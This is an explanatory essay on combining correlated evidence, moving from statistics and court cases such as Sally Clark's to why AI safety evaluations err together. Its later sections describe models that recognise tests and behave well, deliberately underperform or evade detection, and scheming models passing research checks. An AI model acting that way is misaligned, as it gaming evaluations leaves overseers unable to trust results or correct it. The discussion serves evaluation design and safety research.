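With many tests, the chain rule needs more conditional ratios than anyone can estimate. A simpler approach is to assume the tests are equally accurate and equally correlated, then calculate how many independent tests would carry as much information. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) gives this number for sources whose errors are normally distributed.

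Suppose k tests each give a score equal to some true value plus an error. Every error has variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of the average score adds up k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, then divides by k²:

$$\text{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)r\sigma^2}{k^2} = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

The average of n independent tests has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of tests:

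$$n = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, quote Clemen and Winkler's result in this form for a panel of experts. As k grows, n approaches 1/r and never exceeds it:

| Number of tests | r = 0.1 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| No limit | 10 | 4 | 2 |

Ten tests with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand would be worth just under 2, which is the upper bound for any number of tests. Clemen and Winkler call such upper bounds "remarkably low".

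The same number corrects a likelihood ratio. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, and dangerous systems average d standard deviations higher on every test. A score of x, measured in standard deviations above the harmless average, then has a log likelihood ratio of d(x − d/2). For all k scores together:

$$\log LR(x_1,\dots,x_k) = \frac{1}{1+(k-1)r}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log LR(x_i)$$

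Multiplying the likelihood ratios of k scores ignores the correlation r between them, which overstates the logarithm of the combined ratio by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)r. For example, ten scores that each have a likelihood ratio of 2 give a product of 1,024, which raises a 5% prior probability of danger to 98%. If the correlation is 0.5, the correct combined ratio is 2 to the power 1.8, or about 3.5, and the probability of danger is 16%. Even with infinitely many such scores, it would rise only to 17%.

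For yes-or-no results, the formula is only a rough guide. In the running example, it counts two positives with a correlation of 0.5 as 1.33 tests, which gives a combined ratio of 8 to the power 1.33, or 16, while the exact figure is 13.1. At a correlation of 0.25, the formula gives 28 and the exact figure is 20.9. The formula overstates the ratio here because false positives are rare, and a modest correlation then lowers the ratio more than the normal model predicts. For two clean results at a correlation of 0.5, the formula is close, giving 0.135 when the exact figure is 0.140.

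The value of r has to be the correlation between errors. Broomell and Budescu describe a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine estimated its yearly advertising pages, and their estimates had an average correlation of 0.60. Putting 0.60 into the formula would give an effective number of 1.6 people. But the estimates agreed partly because advertising really did rise and fall, so the correlation between their errors could have been lower and the effective number higher. For the same reason, using the correlation between evaluation scores across a mix of dangerous and harmless systems would understate the effective number of evaluations.

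### When dependence makes evidence stronger

The numerator and denominator of a joint ratio come from different groups of systems, so dependence can push the ratio either way. Renooij shows in *Evidence Evaluation* that the error from ignoring one dependence can offset the error from ignoring another. In the running example, a correlation of 0.5 only among dangerous systems would raise the ratio for two positives from 64 to 72, because both evaluations would flag the same dangerous system more often without sharing more false alarms. The same correlation would make two clean results weaker evidence of safety, leaving a 0.77% probability of danger instead of 0.26%. Since false reassurance after two clean results comes from shared misses, while false alarm after two positives comes from shared false positives, a developer worried about false reassurance has reason to look for dependence among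 positive controls first.

Negative correlation makes agreement between tests stronger evidence. If harmless systems that set off one evaluation were less likely than others to set off the second, joint false positives would be rarer than under independence. A correlation of −0.05 in both groups nearly doubles the likelihood ratio for two positives, to 115, and raises the probability of danger to 86%. Anyone claiming this benefit needs good data, because a small sample could not detect the drop in joint false positives that produces it, from 1% of harmless systems to 0.55%.

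Positive correlation can also help when one test is much better than the other. Let d₁ and d₂ be the separations of two normally distributed tests, meaning the distance between the average scores of dangerous and harmless systems in standard deviations. The separation of the pair is their Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the correlation between scores. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) uses this distance to explain Clemen and Winkler's result. With the same correlation r in both groups, it is:

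$$d^2 = \frac{d_1^2+d_2^2-2r\,d_1d_2}{1-r^2}$$

Independent tests would give d₁² + d₂². For positive r, the pair does better than that when

$$r > \frac{2d_1d_2}{d_1^2+d_2^2}$$

For two equally good tests, the threshold correlation is 1, so positive correlation always reduces their combined information. If the tests' separations are 2 and 0.5, the threshold is 0.47, and correlations above it increase the combined information. At a correlation of 0.25, the weaker test adds nothing, so the pair's separation is 2, the same as the better test's. At 0.8, the pair's separation is 2.7, compared with 2.1 for independent tests.

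The weaker test helps in this case because it measures the error in the better one. Suppose a strict grader raises the scores on both tests, and the second test hardly responds to danger. A high score on the second test then suggests that the grader was strict, so the developer should mark down the first score. If a system scores 2 on both tests, where harmless systems average 0, multiplying the separate ratios gives 17.7, which would be strong evidence of danger. The correct ratio at a correlation of 0.8 is 0.41, which is evidence against danger.

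But the correction depends on an accurate estimate of the correlation. If the correlation is actually 0.25, the same two scores have a likelihood ratio of 7.4, so a developer who wrongly assumed 0.8 would treat evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

### Programs that multiply

A naive Bayes classifier multiplies probabilities as if every finding were conditionally independent. Many medical diagnosis programs have worked this way, and researchers have compared some of their probabilities with what patients turned out to have. A program is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the patients it gives a 30% probability of disease have it.

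*International application of a new probability algorithm* compared two programs that estimate the probability of coronary artery disease. CADENZA applied Bayes' theorem to figures from published medical studies, and the other program used a discriminant function, a formula that weighs all the findings together. CADENZA overestimated the probability of disease by an average of 16 percentage points among Hungarian patients and 11 among American ones, while the discriminant function overestimated it by 10 and 5. Among Swiss patients, CADENZA was 2 points too high and the discriminant function 7 points too low. Double counting could explain part of CADENZA's overestimates, but the discriminant function's errors must have another cause, such as a difference between these patients and those it was developed on.

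Detrano and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of assuming independence. They studied 303 patients who had an exercise test, a heart scan and an X-ray film of the heart before doctors examined their coronary arteries directly. They used data from 152 of the patients to help estimate probabilities of severe disease for the other 151, in four ways:

| Prior | Test data | Assumes independence | Fit to the patients' actual disease |
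|---|---|---|---|
| Published studies | Published studies | Yes | Worst |
| Published studies | The 152 patients | Yes | Middle |
| Published studies | The 152 patients | No | Middle |
| The 152 patients | The 152 patients | No | Best |

Detrano and colleagues concluded that a formula fitted to data is more accurate than Bayes' theorem applied to published figures with independence assumed. Dropping the independence assumption while keeping the same data sources made little difference. Most of the improvement came from using test data and priors from similar patients. A group of 151 is too small to rule out a moderate effect of dependence, but the result is a reason not to blame every miscalibrated probability on double counting.

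Later work measures the dependence more directly. *Defining the True Sensitivity of Culture for the Diagnosis of Melioidosis* fitted the results of five tests for a bacterial infection with a model that assumed independence. The model predicted that 49 patients would be positive on all five, but 69 were. Because the researchers had no perfect test for infection, they used whatever sensitivities and specificities made the model best match the data, and it still predicted too few patients positive on all five.

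The size of the error can also vary with the hypothesis. *A Novel Bayesian General Medical Diagnostic Assistant Achieves Superior Accuracy* gives the example of pain, swelling and redness in a knee. In several kinds of arthritis, all three are aspects of the same inflammation, so counting each in full would exaggerate the evidence. But a slipped disc in the lower back can cause knee pain without swelling or redness. Applying the same discount for overlap to every diagnosis would therefore be wrong for some of them.

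Even when the average error in a simulation is small, errors of that size can greatly distort a likelihood ratio. Renooij generated 1,000 random sets of probabilities for each of ten patterns of dependence. With two pieces of evidence, assuming independence changed the probability of the evidence under a given hypothesis by 0.057 on average. In the running example with a correlation of 0.5, the error among harmless systems is smaller, at 0.045. But the true probability of two false positives is only 0.055, so assuming independence reduces it to 0.01, and this error alone inflates the ratio from 13.1 to 72.

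### Good rankings with wrong probabilities

Detrano and colleagues' four methods ranked patients by risk of disease equally well, but their probabilities differed in how well they fitted the patients. A ranking depends only on the order of the probabilities, and multiplying dependent likelihood ratios can make the probabilities far too extreme without changing their order.

Ten equally correlated normal tests show how. At a correlation of 0.5, multiplication makes every log likelihood ratio 5.5 times too large. With a prior of 5%, five systems would get these probabilities:

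| Correct likelihood ratio | Correct probability of danger | Probability from multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 70% |
| 4 | 17% | 99.1% |
| 8 | 30% | 99.98% |

Both methods rank the five systems in the same order, so they would score the same on a test of how well they separate dangerous systems from harmless ones. But a developer who withholds any system with at least a 50% probability of danger would, after multiplying the likelihood ratios, withhold systems whose correct probability is only 8%.

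Naive Bayes classifiers often have high accuracy for a related reason. Renooij explains that such a classifier makes the best possible choice as long as it gives the most probable hypothesis the highest probability. It still chooses correctly if it puts that probability at 99% when the correct figure is 55%. It chooses wrongly when an exaggerated ratio moves the probability across the cut-off. This happens after two positives in the running example, where multiplication gives 77% but the correct figure at a correlation of 0.5 is 41%.

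An AI developer can test a ranking by mixing positive controls with ordinary models and checking which score higher. Calibration is harder to test, because the developer chooses the share of positive controls in the mix, and that share is no evidence of how common danger is among real systems.

Multiplication can even rank systems wrongly if some evaluations overlap more than others. Suppose a developer has three evaluations with the running example's accuracy. The first two always give the same result, and the third is independent of them. One system is positive on the first two and negative on the third, while another has the opposite results. Each system has produced one positive and one negative result that are independent of each other, so each has an 8.6% probability of danger. Multiplying all three likelihood ratios gives 43% for the system that was positive on the duplicated evaluations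 and 2% for the other.

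## Sally Clark and the multiplication of dependent probabilities in court

Experts and prosecutors in criminal trials have also multiplied probabilities without showing them to be independent. In the best-known case, an English jury convicted Sally Clark, a solicitor, of murdering her two baby sons.

### The trial and the appeals

Christopher Clark died in December 1996, aged 11 weeks, and his brother Harry in January 1998, aged 8 weeks. According to the Court of Appeal's *Clark, R v* (2003), the pathologist Alan Williams first attributed Christopher's death to a lung infection. After examining Harry, who he thought had died from shaking, Williams decided that Christopher's death was unnatural too. In November 1999 the jury found Sally Clark guilty of both murders by 10 votes to 2.

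Most of the trial concerned disputed medical evidence, but the paediatrician Roy Meadow also gave the jury a statistic about sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), or cot death, in which a baby dies suddenly and a full investigation finds no explanation. The government-funded CESDI study had estimated the risk at 1 in 8,543 for families like the Clarks, with a wage earner, an older mother and no smoker. Meadow multiplied this figure by itself and told the jury that the chance of two such deaths was about 1 in 73 million. He compared it to backing an 80-to-1 winner of the Grand National, a horse race, four years running.

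Clark's first appeal failed in 2000. The judges accepted that the figure did not help decide whether two deaths that had already happened were natural, but they thought the rest of the evidence was overwhelming.

Her lawyers then learned of laboratory results that Williams had never disclosed. The tests had found a bacterium, *Staphylococcus aureus*, in the fluid around Harry's brain and spine, which is normally sterile. At the second appeal, in January 2003, one expert said that infection had probably killed Harry, and another disagreed. The Court of Appeal found the two experts equally impressive. Since a jury might have believed the first, the court quashed the verdict on Harry. It also quashed the verdict on Christopher, because the evidence about his death would not have proved murder on its own.

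The statistic was therefore not the reason Clark went free. The judges heard only brief argument about it but said it would probably have been a separate ground for allowing the appeal.

### Squaring the risk

Meadow squared 1 in 8,543, using it as the risk of both a first cot death and a second one after it. The Royal Statistical Society (2001) objected that this is valid only if cot deaths within a family are independent, which would need empirical support. It thought independence unlikely, because siblings may share unknown genetic or environmental risks. CESDI had warned that its figures left out any family risks beyond the three it measured, but the jury saw its table without the accompanying text. According to Plus' *Beyond reasonable doubt*, CESDI gave the squared figure only for the case where siblings' deaths are unrelated.

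Known risk factors alone are enough to make cot deaths in the same family dependent. *Recurrence rates for sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS)* (Campbell, Hall and colleagues, 2008) gives a risk of cot death ranging from 1 in 8,543 for families with none of three risk factors to 1 in 214 for families with all three. Campbell and colleagues then assumed that deaths were independent among families with the same number of factors. A family that has lost one baby is more likely than others to be at high risk, so the predicted risk of a second death, averaged over bereaved families, was 1 in 679, compared with a risk of about 1 in 1,300 for all families.

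Meadow's starting figure already allowed for the three known risk factors, so squaring it would have been correct if no others mattered. Campbell and colleagues tested whether others did, using the largest study of bereaved families, which recorded 18 second cot deaths among 6,373 families. If the known factors were common in those families, their model predicted 14 second deaths, with a 95% interval of 7 to 21, which is consistent with the 18 recorded. If the factors were only as common as in CESDI, it predicted 5, with an interval of 2 to 11, and some further cause must have linked the deaths. The study did not report the families' risk factors, and Campbell and colleagues concluded that nobody knows how large the extra risk is, if there is any.

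Sesardic (2007) defended Meadow in *Sudden Infant Death or Murder?*, quoting several specialists who believed that a first cot death does not raise the risk of a second. Bereaved parents might also take more care with the next baby, which would lower the risk. Sesardic argued that any increase in risk was unlikely to be more than fourfold, which would change 1 in 73 million to 1 in 18 million. This weakens the Royal Statistical Society's claim that the error was probably very large, but it does not excuse presenting the squared figure to a jury with no evidence of independence. Still, 1 in 18 million would have sounded almost as damning, so correcting the squaring would have done little to help Clark unless someone also explained what the number meant.

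### The prosecutor's fallacy

The figure of 1 in 73 million was, at best, the probability that two babies born into a family like the Clarks' would both die of SIDS. The jury needed the probability that Clark's sons had died naturally, given that both were dead. Mistaking the first probability for the second is the prosecutor's fallacy. The Royal Statistical Society pointed out that two murders are also very unlikely, and that what matters is the relative likelihood of the two explanations.

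The same mistake is easy to make with AI evaluations. In the running example with independent errors, only 1% of harmless systems fail both evaluations, but a system that fails both still has a 23% chance of being harmless.

Even the judgment that freed Clark contains a version of the fallacy. The Court of Appeal wrote that if one of the deaths was not SIDS, the chance that the other was SIDS would be 1 in 8,543. But that figure is the chance that a newborn baby in such a family will die of SIDS, which is far lower than the chance that a baby who has already died was a SIDS case.

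Comparing SIDS with murder also left out other natural causes. The doctors at the trial largely agreed that Harry's death was not a true case of SIDS, and the verdict was later overturned because of evidence of an infection, a natural cause other than SIDS. Even a correct probability of two SIDS deaths would not have been the probability that Clark was innocent.

The prosecution also listed seven similarities between the deaths, such as Clark having been alone with each baby when he fell ill. The Court of Appeal dismissed most of them. Mothers are often alone with young babies, so Clark being alone with hers is about as likely if the deaths were natural as if they were murders. The likelihood ratio is close to 1, and adding more such facts to the list would not have strengthened the case.

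### Two cot deaths or two murders

Ray Hill, a mathematician who campaigned for Clark's release, compared cot death and murder as explanations in *Multiple sudden infant deaths* (2004). He used a figure of about 30 infant homicides a year among 650,000 births in England and Wales, or 1 in 21,700. With a cot-death risk of 1 in 1,300, cot deaths are about 17 times as common as homicides. Hill put the probability of a second murder after a first at 0.0078, and concluded that two cot deaths in a family are about nine times as likely as two murders. These figures imply that a first cot death makes a second between five and six times as likely. In 2002 he had estimated that it was 10 to 22 times as likely.

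Sesardic rejected most of this. Hill's estimate for repeat murder came from a study that families joined voluntarily, and guilty parents might have declined to take part. Hill also assumed that recorded causes of death were correct. If 10% of recorded cot deaths were hidden murders, the true number of murders would be more than twice the recorded number. Sesardic also thought a probability of murder below 1% was far too low for a baby living with a parent who had already killed. He used 10% instead, a figure taken from a writer who called it almost certainly too high.

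| | Hill | Sesardic |
|---|---|---|
| Cot deaths for each murder | 17 | 5.6 |
| Probability of a second cot death after a first | about 0.4% | 0.07% |
| Probability of a second murder after a first | 0.78% | 10% |
| Two cot deaths to two murders | 9 to 1 | 1 to 25 |

Sesardic's odds in the table assume that cot deaths are independent. If one cot death in a family made a second four times as likely, the odds would still favour murder by six or seven to one. Both sets of odds are priors, so they leave out the medical evidence about the Clark babies.

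The two estimates differ most on the rate of repeat murder, by a factor of 13. Nobody can measure this rate directly, because it concerns families in which a first murder went undetected. The comparison depends as much on whether one murder makes another more likely as on whether one cot death does, though much of the public argument was about the cot death question.

Studies of repeated deaths have not settled the matter. According to Newswise's *Repeated unexpected infant deaths most likely to be from natural causes*, the researchers who followed the 6,373 families said that most repeat deaths were natural, and that they had probably included most families with two or three sudden deaths in recent years. Sesardic replied that the researchers had counted some suspicious deaths as SIDS, including some in families with confirmed child abuse.

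The probabilities of the two explanations must also be for the same kind of family. Meadow's 1 in 73 million for two SIDS deaths is for low-risk families, where infant murder is also rarer. Comparing it with the probability of two murders in the whole population, about 1 in 2.8 million families by Hill's figures, would make murder look 26 times as likely as SIDS.

### Collins and de Berk

In *People v. Collins* (1968), the Supreme Court of California overturned a robbery conviction that rested partly on multiplication. Witnesses had seen a blonde woman with a ponytail run from the robbery to a yellow car, which a Black man with a beard and moustache then drove away. The prosecutor asked the jury to assume these probabilities:

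| Characteristic | Assumed probability |
|---|---|
| Partly yellow car | 1/10 |
| Man with a moustache | 1/4 |
| Woman with a ponytail | 1/10 |
| Woman with blonde hair | 1/3 |
| Black man with a beard | 1/10 |
| Interracial couple in a car | 1/1,000 |

The product of these probabilities is 1 in 12 million. The prosecutor had no data for any of them, and several overlap. Most men with beards have moustaches, and a Black man with a blonde woman is usually an interracial couple, so the last factor largely counts the same facts again. The court added that even a correct product would give only the frequency of such couples, not the probability that the defendants were innocent. It calculated that if the area had about 12 million couples and at least one matched the description, the chance that another matched was over 40%.

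The case against Lucia de Berk, a Dutch nurse, involved a different kind of product. For each of three hospital wards, a statistician calculated the probability that so many suspicious incidents would fall in her shifts by chance. On the first ward she had worked 142 of 1,029 shifts, and all eight incidents happened during them, which has a probability of about 1 in 9 million. He multiplied this by 27, the number of nurses on the ward, because the same thing could have happened to any of them by chance, and got about 1 in 335,000. The figures for the other two wards were about 1 in 73 and 1 in 14, and the product of all three was 1 in 342 million.

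Each of these figures is a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if only chance is at work. Multiplying p-values exaggerates the evidence even when they are independent. A nurse who worked on ten wards and had a completely ordinary p-value of 0.5 on each would get a product below 1 in 1,000. A standard correction, Fisher's method, calculates how often chance would make the product of three independent p-values as small as x:

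$$P = x\left(1 + L + \frac{L^2}{2}\right), \qquad L = -\ln x$$

For de Berk's wards this gives about 1 in 1.6 million, more than 200 times the figure the court heard. Even this probability is too small to trust, because nurses' shifts and patients' crises both come in clusters, and hospital staff classified some incidents as suspicious when they already suspected her. De Berk received a life sentence in 2003. A court acquitted her in 2010, after medical experts re-examined the deaths and found natural explanations.

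### A correction for DNA evidence

DNA evidence also relies on multiplication, but geneticists have measured the dependence and corrected for it. A DNA profile records two gene variants at each of several places in the genome. If variants A and B have frequencies $p_A$ and $p_B$, the simple formula for the probability that a random person has one of each is $2p_Ap_B$. Multiplying the probabilities for each place gives the probability that a random person matches the whole profile.

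This understates the chance of a match between people from the same ethnic or regional group, because they share ancestors. Some American courts excluded DNA evidence over this problem in the early 1990s. Balding and Nichols published a solution in 1994, using a number θ that measures how closely related members of a group are. Once we have seen n variants at one place, m of them A, the probability that the next is A becomes:

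$$\frac{m\theta + (1-\theta)p_A}{1+(n-1)\theta}$$

The suspect's profile supplies the first two variants, A and B. The formula then gives the probability that another member of the group has an A, and, once that A is included, the probability that the same person's other variant is a B. Since the two can come in either order, the probability of a match is:

$$\frac{2\,[\theta+(1-\theta)p_A]\,[\theta+(1-\theta)p_B]}{(1+\theta)(1+2\theta)}$$

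If both variants have a frequency of 0.1, the simple formula gives a match probability of 0.02. The corrected formula gives 0.0295 when θ is 0.03, a cautious value. Over six such places, the probability of a match rises from 1 in 15.6 billion to 1 in 1.5 billion. The US National Research Council recommended this correction in 1996 for cases where the suspect and the culprit may belong to the same group, and courts now routinely accept evidence that uses it.

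The correction is credible because geneticists estimate θ from measured differences between populations. Meadow had no such measurement, and neither did the prosecutor in *Collins*. But θ covers only distant shared ancestry. A full brother of the suspect would match at each of these places with probability 0.305, and at all six with probability about 1 in 1,240. If the defence says that a brother committed the crime, that is the relevant probability, not 1 in 1.5 billion. Anyone who multiplies probabilities therefore needs evidence about their dependence under each explanation that could be true, including those the other side proposes.

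## Why AI evaluations tend to err together

Evaluations of an AI system are less likely to be independent than cot deaths in one family, because one developer usually designs, runs and grades most of them on the same model. A factor that makes several evaluations err together is a common cause. Some lead to false reassurance, some to false alarms, and a few to either.

### What evaluations share

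Capability evaluations depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and computing time that testers use to bring out what a system can do. Weak elicitation makes every evaluation that relies on it more likely to miss a dangerous system. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from tests of how well AI models tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. An earlier benchmark had asked every model the same five questions, chosen because they worked well with GPT-4.1. When Li and colleagues chose questions for each model separately, some models scored up to 0.08 higher on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while GPT-5.4 scored about the same. A developer who elicits every model in the same way cannot know in advance which models' abilities it will underestimate.

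Evaluations also share tasks. Test writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that has learned to refuse one version of a request may refuse the others. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, corrects for this with the same formula that gives the effective number of tests. If each template yields 25 prompts and answers within a template have a correlation of 0.1, a benchmark of 520 prompts is equivalent to about 153 independent ones. Kaur also compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests, and found that they cover a narrow and partly redundant range. A model trained to refuse that kind of request could pass both and still help someone who asked differently, so the errors caused by shared tasks are mostly false clean results.

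Many evaluations run on the same scaffold, the software or instructions around a model that guide it through a task. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) tested four scaffolds on three leading models. One scaffold, meant to get models to help with checking their answers, raised one model's score to the maximum and left another's unchanged. A scaffold that suits a model badly could make it seem less capable than it is across a whole suite of capability tests. In propensity tests, the error can go either way, because a scaffold that encourages caution may hide bad tendencies and one that encourages recklessness may exaggerate them.

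A single grader model often reads the transcripts from many evaluations and decides whether the system misbehaved. A grader that is too lenient produces false negatives in all of them, and one that is too strict produces false positives. Tests that are scored automatically, such as by checking whether an attack on a practice network worked, avoid this shared source of error.

The wording of a question can greatly change the grader's answers. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to classify transcripts from two benchmarks, one of coding and one of professional work. It correctly identified at most 5% of them as tests when asked about the motivation behind the interaction, but more than 89% when asked where the interaction came from.

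Graders from different companies can still make correlated errors. In another experiment, six models from three companies judged transcripts of real use that the same six models had produced. All six rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use, and which model wrote a transcript explained 11% of the variation in scores, when it should have explained none. The judges showed little bias towards their own company's models. They were judging only whether a transcript came from a test, and graders might do better or worse at spotting dangerous behaviour.

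Evaluations designed around the same threat model, the developer's idea of how harm would come about, tend to wrongly clear systems that are dangerous in some other way. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company often creates evaluations after identifying a failure in a model, so these tests are designed to detect failures it already knows about. Souly and colleagues tested only for sabotage of safety research and listed this as a limitation. A model that would never sabotage research but would steal passwords could pass any number of such tests.

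Finally, developers usually run a suite on one checkpoint, a saved version of the model. If they then train the model further, every result may be out of date in the same direction. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted how two models refuse high-risk requests because they had become less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals). Tests from before the adjustment would overstate the danger of the released models. Changes that weaken a model's refusals would have the opposite effect. Tests can also err in this way if they leave out safeguards that users will face. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of harmful requests run without system-level safeguards. This is a sound way to study the model, but it makes the deployed system look more dangerous than it is.

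### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises when it is being evaluated can distort the results of every test it recognises, whatever the test measures. It might behave well because it is under test, or deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous capability, and either can make a dangerous model appear safe. Li and colleagues point out that awareness can also make a model look worse if it misbehaves because it thinks a simulation has no consequences, or more capable if it uses its knowledge of the test to cheat.

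Recent models are good at recognising tests when asked. Li and colleagues gave 12 models 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use. In randomly chosen pairs of one evaluation and one real use, the models rated the evaluation as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, counting ties as half. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

It is harder to measure how often models consider, unprompted, that they might be under test. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online digest of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model privately did so in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural suite. Anthropic's researchers detected this from the model's internal activity. They found clear awareness in 7.6% of turns, and in most of these (6.5% of all turns) the model wrote nothing about it, so a grader who read only the text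 would have missed them.

Several later models show more awareness of being tested. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. It also reported significant awareness in Mythos 5, some of which the model did not put into words. OpenAI found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, tested GPT-6 Astra and concluded that "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment, according to a statement reported by Transformer.

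A model's awareness that it is being tested makes evaluations err together only if it changes how the model behaves. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test. The model then cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions, but its results on other evaluations changed little. Anthropic judged the effects on Opus 4.8's behaviour to be modest. Google's Gemini 4 Argon is much more aware of being tested than its predecessors, and thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* finds evidence both for and against this affecting its results.

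Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, measured how often six OpenAI models respected warnings in an evaluation and in comparable situations from real use. The figures below are from Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' reasoning mentioned being under test in 57% to 84% of evaluation runs, compared with 5% to 23% of real cases. Surprisingly, all six respected warnings less often in the evaluation, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

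The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain much of the gap. They respected warnings 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about this, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick. In another experiment by Hsu and Arnesen, telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose shifted its behaviour substantially in opposite directions. Their matching of tests to real cases was only approximate. If the finding holds more widely, awareness of being tested could push some evaluations in a suite towards false positives and others towards false clean results, depending on what the model guesses about each.

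### The limit on clean results

Suppose a dangerous model has a 0.3 probability of recognising a whole suite of tests, in which case it behaves well on all of them. Otherwise, each test independently flags it with probability 0.8. The tests never flag a harmless model.

Each test then has a sensitivity of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so one clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.44. Multiplying five of these gives 0.016. But a dangerous model can get five clean results either by recognising the suite or by escaping all five tests through luck:

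$$LR(\text{five clean}) = 0.3 + 0.7\times 0.2^5 = 0.3002$$

With a prior of 5%, the two methods give these probabilities of danger:

| Clean results | Correct ratio | Danger | Ratio from multiplication | Danger from multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.440 | 2.3% | 0.440 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 0.328 | 1.7% | 0.194 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 0.300 | 1.6% | 0.016 | 0.09% |
| 10 | 0.300 | 1.6% | 0.0003 | 0.001% |

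Multiplying the likelihood ratios from five clean results makes the danger look about 18 times smaller than it is. The effective number of tests is only 1.5, and running a thousand more would not raise it, because tests of the same kind cannot catch dangerous models that recognise the suite. The first clean result rules out most of the dangerous models that did not recognise it. Models that did recognise it make up 68% of the dangerous models with one clean result and 99.9% of those with five.

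Positive results do not have this limit. With no false alarms, a single positive result proves danger, however many clean results come with it.

Kaur explains the limit with the data processing inequality, a theorem which says that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. In the example, danger affects the results only through the model's policy, meaning how it decides to behave under test. If a developer could observe the policy directly, the discovery that a model had decided to behave well would have a likelihood ratio of 0.3, because 30% of dangerous models and all harmless ones do so. Test results are an imperfect view of that policy, so they cannot be stronger evidence of safety than the policy itself. For any set of results r and possible policies a:

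$$\frac{P(r\mid D)}{P(r\mid \text{not }D)}=\frac{\sum_a P(r\mid a)\,P(a\mid D)}{\sum_a P(r\mid a)\,P(a\mid \text{not }D)}\;\ge\;\min_a\frac{P(a\mid D)}{P(a\mid \text{not }D)}$$

The same limit applies when information is measured in bits, where one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. At a prior of 5%, learning for certain whether a model is dangerous would provide 0.286 bits on average, and knowing the policy would provide 0.175. One test already provides 0.135 bits, and more tests can't raise the total above 0.175. Five tests with the same sensitivity but independent errors would provide 0.277 bits.

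The limit equals the probability that a dangerous model recognises the suite and behaves well, which nobody has measured. The 29% for Mythos Preview is the share of transcripts in which that model considered that it might be under test, so it doesn't estimate the limit. A dangerous model might recognise tests more often, or recognise them and misbehave anyway. If the limit were 0.1, the probability of danger could fall as low as 0.5%, but if it were 0.6, the probability could fall no lower than 3.1%.

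A clean result can raise the probability of danger, even on tests that catch some dangerous models. After assessing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) warned that it could become more concerned if future models show far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they may have learned to evade detection. Suppose that only 40% of harmless models get a clean result, because the rest have small flaws. Suppose also that 60% of dangerous models recognise the test suite and behave perfectly, while the rest fail. A clean result then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises the probability of danger from 5% to 7.3%.

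### Hidden assumptions in safety research

Evaluations can also err together because they share the reasoning that connects their results to safety. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, discusses a future in which AI agents do most of the research on whether their successors are safe. In its example, ten research papers each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming looks low. But all ten might rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and the true probability would then be much higher.

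Bowkis and colleagues give no numbers, but the earlier calculation fits their example. Suppose the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong. A scheming model passes each paper's test half the time if the theory is right, and always if it is wrong. A model that is not scheming always passes. Each paper alone has a likelihood ratio of 0.55, and multiplying ten of these lowers a 5% prior to about 0.01%. The correct ratio for all ten is 0.10, which leaves a probability of 0.5%. Adding more papers cannot lower the ratio below the 10% chance that their shared theory is wrong.

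Bowkis and colleagues name three sources of such correlation. AI agents may share training data, weights (the numbers adjusted during training) and the biases of whatever rewarded them in training. Human reviewers share biases, and research projects share methods and concepts. Some of these links are easy to find, as when two papers use the same technique, but others are unknown, and a group of papers can depend on one another even if no two are correlated. The links can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to interfere with its own training, all the papers that had ruled this out fail together.

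Relying on a few key papers would make the correlations simpler, but someone would have to choose those papers well. Bowkis and colleagues suggest Bayesian belief networks instead, which can represent common causes explicitly. Their argument is conceptual and its ten papers are hypothetical, so it does not show how often real safety research has this problem.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) looks for weaknesses shared by alignment techniques, the methods for making AI systems behave as intended. Developers often rely on several techniques in the hope that one will work if another fails. If ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in 10 billion when their failures are independent, but one in ten when they always fail together.

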